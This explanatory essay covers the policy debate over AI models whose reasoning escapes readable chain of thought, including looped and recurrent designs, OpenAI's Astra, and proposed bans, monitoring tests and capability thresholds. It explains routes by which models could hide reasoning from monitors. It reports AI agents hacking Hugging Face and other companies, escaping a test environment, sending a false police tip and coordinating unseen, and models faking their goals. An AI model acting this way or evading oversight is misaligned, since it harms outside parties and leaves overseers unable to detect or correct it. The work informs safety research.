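# Should AI systems that can conceal their reasoning be restricted or paused?

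## What concealed reasoning is and how it became a policy question

Most leading AI models now work through hard problems in writing before they answer or act. This text, usually in English, is called the chain of thought. Developers read it, mostly with the help of other AI models, to catch a model that is about to cheat on a task, deceive a user or break into a computer. Concealed reasoning is the part of a model's computation that affects its behavior but doesn't appear in text that a reader can follow. Every model has some, but in 2026 a dispute began over designs and training methods that would give future models much more of it. The dispute is also about whether governments should restrict such models, or pause work on them, until developers have another way to check what the models do.

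The two sides are arguing about monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's conduct from what the overseer can observe. That evidence can include the model's actions and internal activity as well as its chain of thought, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has relied heavily on the chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) describe monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments a developer uses to justify training or releasing a model.

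### Why a transformer has to write things down

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly every frontier model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. In a single pass, the model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends the vector through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it with its own learned arithmetic. The model then produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

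During a pass, each layer can also draw on vectors that the model computed for earlier tokens, but information in this design moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 80 computes a useful intermediate result, layer 5 cannot use it, on this pass or any later one, until the model has turned the result into a token and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) rests much of its case for reading the chain of thought on the argument that any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text somewhere.

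If we assume for simplicity that each layer of a model performs one step, a model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes to solve a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. Any information that goes from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next must go as text.

Each token of text carries little information. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, calculate that a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the vector. They compare a model in this position to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing notes. This limits the model's performance, but it also means that anyone who wants to check on the model can read the notes.

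Models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, grew much longer with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced to the public with o1-preview in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many chains of thought and training strengthens the ones that end in a good result. Ideally, nobody grades the chain itself. As Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*, rewarding only outcomes puts no direct pressure on a model to keep a bad idea out of its chain of thought, but plenty of pressure on it to make the final answer look harmless.

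Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be informative. On some tasks the model cannot succeed without writing out its reasoning (necessity), and models often write it out even when they don't need to (propensity). Necessity is the more robust reason because it would hold even for a model with every incentive to conceal its reasoning. But it ensures only that some of the information the model uses is in the text, not that people can understand that information or that the incriminating part is included. Korbak and colleagues attribute today's legibility to habits that models pick up from the human writing they train on, and those habits can change. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Sabotage, or a model's copying itself out of its developer's control, probably would, since both take planning. Other dangerous acts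 may require very little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust these systems with high-stakes work.

### Four routes past the reader

Computation within a single pass is the oldest and most ordinary way for a model to reason out of view. Nobody reads the computation between a transformer's bottom and top layers the way they would read a page of notes, and the amount of useful work that fits there has been growing. Developers can increase it by adding layers or by training better models. Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, falls. When a new model needs only one pass to reach an answer for which its predecessor needed a page of notes, its reasoning leaves no text to read, and no rule about unusual architectures would cover it.

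Opaque recurrence is the route to concealed reasoning that caused the alarm of 2026. A model with this design feeds its internal vectors back through its layers without turning them into text. The design has a mild form and a strong form, which people often conflated in the public debate.

The mild form is the looped transformer, or recurrent depth. The model passes the same input through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. A model with P ordinary layers and a block of B layers that runs R times has an effective depth of P + R × B. With P = 4, B = 2 and R = 4, the model stores six layers but has an effective depth of 12. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a 44-layer model without storing extra weights. Looping is attractive because it offers better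 performance from a smaller and cheaper model. The loop ends when the model writes its token, and the next pass starts again at the first layer.

In the strong form, the vector from the top of the stack goes straight back to the bottom, replacing the written notes. A model with L layers can then run L × T layers of computation over T steps without producing readable text, and nothing in the design limits T. With 100 layers and 1,000 steps, that makes 100,000 layers in a row, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to produce text after every 100. This is the strict meaning of "neuralese." Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that such a vector could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token, and they cite a 2024 paper from Meta that implemented the idea on an experimental scale. Researchers call the number of consecutive steps a model can take before it must write something readable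 its opaque serial depth. The looped transformer raises this number by a fixed amount, while full recurrence removes the limit.

A long chain of thought can also omit or disguise what drove the answer. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Korbak and colleagues list several ways ordinary development could cause it. Heavy training on outcomes alone may let the chain drift away from legible English. Grading the chain for brevity, style or decency teaches the model to tidy it. Grading only the final answer may unintentionally have the same effect, because largely the same weights produce the chain and the answer. A model that has learned that somebody reads its chain of thought might also shape it accordingly.

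A model's chain-of-thought controllability is how well it can do such shaping on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents a low score as reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise the score.

The last route is communication between models. Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams, and a monitor can read the agents' messages as long as they are in text. Latent communication would replace that text with internal vectors. In *AI 2027*, the agents' long-term memory consists of vectors, some of them temporary and some shared by every agent working for a given person or company, so agents can exchange information that no human has ever seen in words. This shared memory is invented for the scenario, but a milder version of the problem already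 exists because models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Pachocki points out that developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the reasoning they have resolved not to grade.

### Hidden by what, and from whom

When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, people can't read its reasoning without tools from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. This is true even if the model was trained to be candid. A chain of thought written in text can still mislead if it omits a relevant consideration that the model could have put into words. Calling this withholding doesn't require any claim about the model's intentions. The two problems need different remedies. Changing the architecture would restore text that vectors had replaced,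 but it wouldn't stop a model from leaving out something important. That takes changes in training, or tests that catch the omission.

It also matters whom the reasoning is hidden from. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Pachocki says this was meant to keep the chain honest for the developer, by protecting it from long-run pressure to supervise it. A lesser reason, he says, is that hiding the chain hinders distillation, in which somebody trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Korbak and colleagues saw the same trade-off but made no recommendation either way. Users who can see the chain can report problems, but a company that expects embarrassment or lawsuits over the chain will be tempted to train it to look safe.

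Reasoning may be more useful to the developer because users cannot see it. Regulators and outside auditors, unlike the developer, see only what the company gives them. If the reasoning exists as readable text, a disclosure rule can fix this. If even the developer cannot follow the reasoning, the only legible thing it can disclose is that the model works this way.

### From a scenario to a public dispute

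The worry that vectors would replace text in AI reasoning predates the frontier product that made it famous. In *AI 2027*, the change happens in March 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help invent the technique and build it into a model named Agent-3. From then on, staff must either ask the model to summarize its own thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with inadequate tools.

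Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote at the time that, to their knowledge, no leading company had yet done this in a frontier model, and they gave an economic explanation. An ordinary transformer training on the sentence "This is an example" can practice predicting every word at once, because it already has the correct input for each position. With full recurrence, the vector for the second word does not exist until the model has processed the first, so training has to proceed one token at a time. They expected the tradeoff to be much more favorable by April 2027. They also said that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make their story much more hopeful.

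The paper by Korbak and colleagues followed in July 2025. Its 41 authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Pachocki signed it, as did two people who would criticize him fourteen months later, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. The signatories described chain-of-thought monitoring as an imperfect method that might not last. They wrote that new architectures, such as an experimental recurrent-depth model, were among the things that could end it.

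The paper's recommendations were modest. Developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model's release) and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. A company with a new architecture that lacked a monitorable chain of thought might consider whether to go ahead, and should document the decision if it released the model. The paper also describes a case in which a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment, or how well the model's aims match what people want of it. None of the signatories promised not to build anything, though critics would soon speak of a red line.

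In the summer of 2026, the subject became more than hypothetical for many people outside the field. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days and also broke into OpenAI's systems. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) puts this attack first in a list of similar cases. OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini got out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a great advantage because the agents had written down much of their reasoning.

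On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its forthcoming flagship. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if accurate, might be the worst setback so far for AI safety and security. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) includes more responses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and recalled that chains of thought had been one of the only means of reconstructing the Hugging Face attack. Several of the experts worried less about Astra itself than that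 other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

Pachocki answered within hours on the social network X. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the model OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny the recurrence, but argued that OpenAI had used so little of it that Astra still depends on written notes.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 100, Astra's passes would be worth at most 200 layers, and the model would still have to write something down after every 200 steps of the 1,000-step problem from earlier. An ordinary transformer with 200 layers would conceal about as much, and it probably wouldn't cause an uproar. Some of the coverage obscured this. Kahn's explanation of looped transformers implies that the final answer is the model's only readable output. That would be true of full neuralese, but Astra still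 writes a chain of thought. Pachocki's reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether OpenAI had built what *AI 2027* describes.

It is less convincing as a reason to relax, because a developer can raise the number of loops in the next model. Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model would gain much from dozens of loops, but a competitor has good reason to find out. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim either. When Hashim asked the company for more detail, it referred him back to Pachocki's post. Some critics thought the number did not matter, because a norm against trading monitorability for performance lasts only until someone makes the first small trade. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which he thought would need careful technical specifications as well as political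 will.

In the same exchange, Pachocki conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture, which matters more than the loops. He set out those reasons on September 6 in *An Alien Mind*: the mixing of private notes with supervised messages, models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and their growing ability to do without written reasoning altogether. OpenAI's own evaluations found Astra less monitorable than its predecessors, which fits his account. His essay calls for "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, a striking request from the chief scientist of the company under criticism.

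In a study published on November 10, he and his colleagues went further and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through the chain of thought as developers scale them up. They warned that their two measures, controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought, are imperfect proxies for monitorability. The causes they identify include some architectural changes, so the critics had reason to watch the design, but a rule that covered only recurrence would leave most of the causes unaddressed. Eight days later, O'Keefe and Winter treated the issue as one of legal accountability and argued that developers must not make AI more capable by building systems that nobody can scrutinize.

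People have proposed five answers. Governments, or the developers by agreement, could bar designs that let a model carry out long reasoning outside readable language. They could allow any design that passes a test of how well overseers can monitor it. They could require developers to disclose how their models reason and to admit outside auditors, and put off any ban until there is more evidence. They could halt frontier development until there is a method of oversight that works. Or they could make no rule to protect readable reasoning, on the view that it is disappearing anyway and that a rule would do more harm than good.

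## The case for barring designs that reason outside language

A bar on opaque designs is the most specific of these proposals. It is usually a joint pledge by frontier developers not to train a large model that does much of its reasoning through opaque recurrence. A government could write the same limit into law, but most researchers who want this limit have appealed to the companies first.

Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 paper on monitorability and had since joined OpenAI, wrote on X during the Astra dispute that the day a frontier lab trains a frontier-scale recurrent model "would be one of the darkest in the current AI era." He did not count Astra as such a model, and he said he would love the labs to commit jointly to never training one. Jasmine Wang, who also signed the 2025 paper, called for a multi-lab commitment to avoid neuralese. Steven Adler wanted the industry to collectively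 rule out the most dangerous forms of training, which could cover more than architecture.

Others who raised the alarm asked for something looser. The standard Daniel Kokotajlo urged on Pachocki, as Kahn reports it, concerns monitorability itself, and a company might be able to meet it with any design. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research supplied much of the argument for a ban without quite proposing one. Greenblatt hoped that it was not too late to avoid the most concerning architectures and that OpenAI would stop where it was. Shlegeris warned that pushing the technique further could massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability. But in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood asks companies only to disclose how much opaque reasoning their designs allow and to publish a policy on the trade-off with performance,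 not to give up any design.

### The argument for agreeing early

The case starts with how much developers now learn by reading models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors catching misbehavior because models often write out what they intend, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack." Researchers have also learned from written reasoning that a model was only pretending to have the goals they wanted, and testers have learned that a test was broken or that the model knew it was being tested. In cases like these there may be no bad action to catch, so a monitor that watches only the model's actions could miss them.

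Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. His opinion carries some weight because his field is the most likely source of a replacement. *What is neuralese?*, an essay written the day after the Astra report, compares the choice to hiring someone for a high-stakes job. The employer can interview the candidate or rely on a research team that may one day decode intentions from brain scans. Candidates sometimes lie in interviews, but no employer would stop interviewing them because the scans might eventually work.

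Full recurrence threatens this tool because the model would no longer need to write out its reasoning. The developer would have to rely on the model's habit of explaining itself, which training might not preserve. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher who also responded to the Astra news, expects that models able to reason privately for long stretches would come to use concepts that people fundamentally don't understand. If he is right, even better tools could not translate that reasoning well.

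Proponents also argue that a company would find it hard to return to written reasoning. Redwood Research notes that dropping an insufficiently monitorable architecture costs less early in research and development. By the time a frontier model has finished training, the company has paid for the run and planned products around it, and the staff who would have to reject the model have spent months making it work. Restoring written reasoning could mean training again from the start. The company would be tempted by a cheaper repair, such as a little extra training to make the model explain itself, whether or not it worked. Mallen adds that teams of agents might also start exchanging vectors because it is more efficient, and that a return to language would then be very costly.

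Some safety researchers think it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it than to block it on a prediction. That is probably true, but clear evidence may not arrive until the design has become hard to withdraw.

Each company has a reason to go first. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also points out that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distill, which appeals to American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them. The gains from full neuralese are much more speculative. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports an informal poll of technical safety researchers, whose median estimate was a tenfold gain in efficiency by the time AI reaches general human ability, though their estimates varied hugely.

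Suppose each of five companies can gain 10 points by switching to an opaque design, but each switch takes 4 points from all five because it makes serious accidents more likely and harder to investigate. Whatever the others do, a company is 10 − 4 = 6 points better off if it switches, so all five switch and each ends up with 10 − 5 × 4 = −10. No company can fix this by holding back alone, but all of them would gain from an agreement that held.

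The real incentives may be less stark, because a company also needs to monitor its own agents. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible development soon, and thinks everyone should want shared bounds. If customers refuse to buy agents that nobody can supervise, a company gains less by switching to designs that reason outside language. But the public could lose most of the benefit of readable reasoning before the company's sales suffered.

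The advocates conclude that the time to agree is before anyone has made the switch, when no company has a product to withdraw or knows whether it would be the one to profit. Even so, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* ends up undecided. It tentatively favors trying to preserve readable reasoning, but warns of a real risk that the effort will backfire. It predicts that neuralese will win anyway if keeping reasoning readable means giving up more than about a threefold gain in efficiency. If the tenfold estimate is even roughly right, a voluntary pledge might only delay the switch. That delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to develop other means of oversight.

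Korbak and colleagues worried that an unconditional promise to preserve the chain of thought could rule out useful safety methods, such as process supervision, in which developers grade the reasoning itself to make it safer. A pledge about architecture mostly avoids this problem, because companies could still experiment with how they train a model's written reasoning, as long as the model has to reason in writing.

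### Why the first model could look harmless

Advocates of barring these designs argue that we might learn very little from building one opaque model to see what happens. A new design could barely change what a model can do without a chain of thought at first, but make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next.

This is likely for ordinary engineering reasons. A company trying recurrence for the first time will probably use a little of it, with training methods it developed for something else. Later teams will learn to get more out of the design and have reason to use more of it.

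According to *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), what models could do without written notes grew for years at about half the rate of what they could do with them. This was good for oversight because the gap between the two kept widening. Suppose, with invented figures, that without notes the best ordinary model can do tasks that take a person 4 minutes, and that this length doubles each generation. If a new design also starts at 4 minutes but quadruples each generation, its ability without notes grows as fast as ability with notes.

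The first models of each kind are identical on this measure. In the second generation, the ordinary model reaches 8 minutes and the opaque one 16, a difference that people could easily attribute to better data or a larger model. By the fourth generation, the ordinary model reaches 32 minutes and the opaque one more than four hours. The trend is now obvious, but the company has spent three generations building on the design.

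Astra doesn't fit this account neatly, because a change did show up in the first model. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* describes a massive increase in Astra's ability to reason without writing out its steps, well above the earlier trend. People still disagree about the cause. OpenAI's researchers attribute the increase to a general jump in intelligence. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth.

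The advocates can fairly say this disagreement shows that even a large and visible change has not settled whether the design is to blame. But it also exposes a weakness in their proposal, because if OpenAI is right, a ban on recurrence would have left Astra almost as hard to monitor as it is now.

### The norm the industry already has

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has already recommended a mild version of the limit. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* was published on January 27, 2026, seven months before the Astra report. Among other norms, it recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability can provide similar insight.

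This works as a conditional moratorium. Developers would hold off on designs that can reason at length in private until researchers can learn about as much from a model's internal activity as they now learn from its chain of thought. Because the moratorium depends on that scientific result, it has no expiry date, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to switch early. The Forum judged in January that interpretability did not yet meet the bar. It added that such methods might eventually do better than reading the chain of thought, so it was not proposing to require written reasoning permanently.

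The words "all else equal" weaken the norm considerably. A company considers an opaque design because it expects the design to be cheaper or more capable, so all else is never equal. Read literally, the norm would only break ties. The Forum clearly meant more than that, because it calls the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of opaque designs and gives the example of a developer who turns down a slight improvement in capability that would make the chain of thought much less legible. But it has no advice for a developer who is offered a large improvement, and it allows other considerations to override several of its recommendations. It also doesn't say who should decide when interpretability has caught up.

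Adler accused OpenAI of crossing a red line, and this norm is the closest thing to a written one. Its text supports two readings. OpenAI could plausibly claim that Astra complies, since the model still needs written reasoning for long problems. A critic could reply that the company was supposed to prefer a more readable design and had one available.

The pledge Korbak and Wang want would have to drop the escape clause and say how much opaque reasoning is too much. OpenAI also left its limit undefined in Astra's system card, where it promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment.

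The companies have since made broader promises. The White House accord that six of them signed on September 29 covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions no restriction on architectures. It reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to negotiate such a restriction.

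### A model with more layers or a model with more loops

Suppose one company builds a model with 32 layers and runs each input through all of them twice, while another builds an ordinary model with 64 layers, so that both models have the same effective depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* sees no inherent reason why the looped model would be harder to monitor. Its author guesses that it would be slightly easier, because using the same weights in both passes restricts what the model can compute. A ban on looping would forbid the looped model but allow the ordinary one, even though, on this view, the ordinary one is at least as hard to monitor.

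This is hard to dispute as a comparison of two finished models. Although Nanda values readable reasoning, he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth. He worried that it would lead to models with a large number of loops.

To get more reasoning outside language, the company with the ordinary model has to train a deeper one, which is slower and more expensive, and the number of layers stays fixed once training is over. The company with the looped model may be able to train it with a few loops and raise the number later, with little or no further training. Researchers have done something similar on a small scale with an experimental model named Huginn, which they trained with 32 loops on average and which could make effective use of 64.

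Greenblatt wrote that Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's was consistent with depth being a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could readily run the model at much greater depth and get better results, whether the model's ability without written reasoning had jumped above trend, and whether the new design made it natural to add far more depth in the next training run. He said he would be a lot less concerned if more loops brought little benefit.

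Even doubling a model's depth is a large change by past standards. Open models have grown little deeper in recent years, and Redwood Research equates a doubling through looping with years of ordinary scaling. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without notes. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six (1.3^2.64 ≈ 2, and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2). This is an upper-end guess for Astra, because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The essay also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one standard test.

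The reply to this objection is that the danger lies in gradual increase. A developer can defend two loops as no worse than a deeper ordinary model, and then defend three as hardly worse than two. *What is neuralese?* reports that some safety researchers already see OpenAI's conduct as a series of such steps, each fairly reasonable and technically within the company's commitments, which could eventually remove every important safeguard.

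Whether companies will keep adding loops is uncertain. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), used the most loops of any model in a literature summary that the essay's author had Claude Fable write. Later experimental models used fewer. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion parameters, used two. Another study found that plain looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. All of these models are tiny by frontier standards, so they can't rule out a race to hundreds of loops, but they suggest that looping may have a natural limit. If the useful maximum is about four loops, the argument from gradual increase would be much weaker against looped transformers, though it would still apply to full recurrence.

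A cap on depth might also come too late. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked experts on the theory of computation what limiting a circuit's depth achieves. He reported that they have so far agreed that the limit has to be very low to achieve much, and that a depth in the hundreds is a "fake bound." This is a problem for both OpenAI's defense of Astra and any plan to make models safe by freezing them at today's depth.

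*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for a line based on the kind of design, and compares it to the taboo on nuclear weapons. A taboo on all nuclear weapons makes little sense judged by explosive power alone, since the smallest are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but everyone can tell when a country has broken it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that once countries permit small nuclear weapons, there is no natural place to stop. The essay makes the same argument about recurrence, and compares a depth threshold that nobody has set to a speed limit without a number.

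The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle which category the taboo should cover. A taboo on all opaque recurrence would be the easiest to state, but by most accounts OpenAI already sells a model that would violate it. The company would have to abandon that design, even though the rule would let a rival build an equally opaque model with more layers. A taboo on full recurrence would require less change, since no developer is known to have trained a frontier model that way, and it would block the design that most clearly removes the need for written reasoning. It would still allow looped transformers, so anyone worried about developers gradually increasing the number of loops would also need a numerical limit.

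## The case for a monitoring test that any design may pass

A monitoring test would let developers use any design, provided they can still catch the finished model misbehaving. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, set out such a rule in 2026. Developers could deploy a model with any number of loops, but only if it could not complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried hard to get it to succeed. The monitor could use any method the developer uses in practice, including reading the chain of thought, checking actions and examining internal activity.

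The rule would apply to deployment inside the company as well as to public release. Infobae's *La IA ya abre cualquier computadora* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in training and had coordinated through message boards without anyone noticing. A rule that covered only public products would not have applied to them. Hubinger's rule might not have either, if a company could claim that a model in training isn't deployed.

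Hubinger says that when developers argue in their risk reports that their models are safe, they currently rely most on the claim that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That is true largely because such sabotage is hard enough that a model has to work it out in writing, and models are still not very good at controlling what they write. He thinks that opaque designs and training that grades the chain of thought are bad almost entirely to the extent that they weaken this argument, so he would test the argument directly.

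Someone who replied to Hubinger doubted that his argument still held after a summer in which both OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to stop their own agents in time. The incidents don't quite refute him, because an agent that nobody is watching closely can do a lot of damage without any skill at concealment. But they show that a good monitor is not enough. A useful test would have to cover everything the company relies on in practice, including how its staff decide which alerts to investigate.

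### Why both camps might accept it

In the kind of test Hubinger has in mind, a model gets an ordinary task, such as fixing software, and a harmful one that it must complete without the monitor noticing. The monitor is another model of about the same ability. Testers want to know whether the model could do this if it tried. They leave aside whether it would choose to, which is harder to establish because a model can behave well in a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

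The result means little unless the model performs as well as it can. Developers call getting it to do so elicitation, and Hubinger considers this the trickiest part of his proposal. For now, he would train the model to succeed at the test, because he expects that current models would fail anyway. He thinks this would eventually be too strict, because a capable model with enough practice against one monitor may learn to beat it, even if nothing in its ordinary training would have taught it to. He would prefer to match the preparation to the pressures the model has faced. If a company had graded its model's chain of thought, for instance, the testers would apply a similar amount of that pressure before the test.

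Hubinger expects supporters and skeptics of readable reasoning to accept the same rule because they disagree largely about something the test would measure. Supporters fear that opaque reasoning will let models hide sabotage. Skeptics answer that interpretability will let auditors follow the hidden reasoning, or that grading the chain of thought might encourage models to write out more of their reasoning. The skeptics' models should pass the test if the skeptics are right and fail if they are wrong. Failure would keep those models out of use without supporters having to define neuralese.

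A company whose model fails the test can improve its monitor until it catches the sabotage, or undo whatever made the model hard to monitor, so the rule doesn't put any level of capability permanently out of reach. An ordinary transformer that becomes able to plan sabotage within a single pass would also fail, though a ban on recurrence would miss it, and the company would have to find another way to monitor the model. That is a large advantage if OpenAI is right that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it became more intelligent.

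Hubinger suggested that the labs might begin with a step short of a binding ban: a joint statement that nobody should deploy a model that fails the test, a joint call for governments to legislate, or a related transparency measure.

### The fight over a finished model

The main objection came from a critic who wanted developers to promise not to train neuralese models at all. The critic found Hubinger's proposal reasonable and tentatively preferred it to no commitment on monitorability, but thought the test would come too late, when the company already had a finished model it badly wanted to use. People could then dispute almost everything about a bad result, including whether the testers had pushed the model too hard and how well a simulated office represented the company's real network. The critic expected the same argument to recur with every new model, with the pressure favoring deployment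 each time.

The company's own interests weaken both of Hubinger's remedies. A company that has to improve its monitor has an interest in finding the improvement sufficient. A company that has to undo a design choice faces retraining costs, which are why advocates of a ban want to agree on one early.

The critic's other main objection was that a test covers only the kinds of misconduct someone thought to test for. A chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Suppose a company replaces written reasoning with vectors and shows that its monitors still catch planted bugs and file theft. It has no evidence about whether they would catch an agent that had begun to slant its research results, and it has lost the text where a reader might have noticed the problem. The critic added that opaque reasoning might make a model more likely to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while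 pretending to share its developer's, an effect that Hubinger's test would not measure.

A defender of the test replied that safety staff can act more easily on harm they have measured than on harm they predict. Without a measurement, they have only a forecast, and the engineers who want the design have their own forecasts. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time.

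OpenAI's decisions about Astra and its successor offer some support to each side. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in September the company gave up on launching the successor after the model did worse in safety tests. The critic thought this would be very difficult, but a test result seems to have made it possible. However, according to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI released Astra even though safety testers told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

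OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the new model was better than the earlier Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that could also see its actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape, so it might have passed a test like Hubinger's. But OpenAI alone decided this was good enough. Rodriguez also points out that under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A monitoring test with that exception would become weaker as competition increased.

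A canceled launch is also an easier case than internal use, which Hubinger cares about most. Customers may never learn that a company is using a model internally, and a company that needs the model for its own research has a strong reason to keep using it.

### Combining the two rules

The critic asked whether developers could adopt both rules, giving up neuralese and promising to keep their models monitorable. Fewer models would then reach the test with problems that were expensive to fix, so the people judging the results would face somewhat less pressure, and interpretability researchers would have more time. The test would still catch models that don't use neuralese but had become too good at reasoning without writing out their steps.

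However, the combined rule forbids the case Hubinger wanted to allow, in which a company has an opaque design and an excellent monitor. A sensible version might lift the ban once monitors had passed a demanding test on smaller opaque models. That would resemble the Frontier Model Forum's conditional moratorium, except that someone would have to specify the test.

The critic was also interested in a version with no pass mark. Companies would publish how monitorable their internally deployed models are, and a third party would certify the methods and the unredacted results. Companies would have less reason to game the tests without a score to reach. They could also report on experiments too rough to use as pass-or-fail tests, such as whether auditors can find a bad tendency that another team has deliberately trained into a model. Redwood Research asked companies for similar disclosure in September.

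### OpenAI's thresholds

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that the industry adopt evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A News says the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, co-wrote the proposal, and traces it to Pachocki's work.

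Pachocki had made the general case in *An Alien Mind*. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that AI progress could continue at its current speed until the systems were improving themselves. He thought nobody was prepared for that, and said OpenAI would hold off on further scaling unilaterally if it had to. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared standards.

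The essay treats alignment as a problem of generalization, meaning the values a model learns in training have to hold in situations its developers never tested. Developers use monitoring to find out when those values fail to hold. Pachocki also saw a reason to keep scaling, because defenders will need strong models to protect computer systems from other strong models. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that he did not accept this as an excuse for reckless progress and wanted labs to show they met safety requirements before scaling up or releasing a more advanced model.

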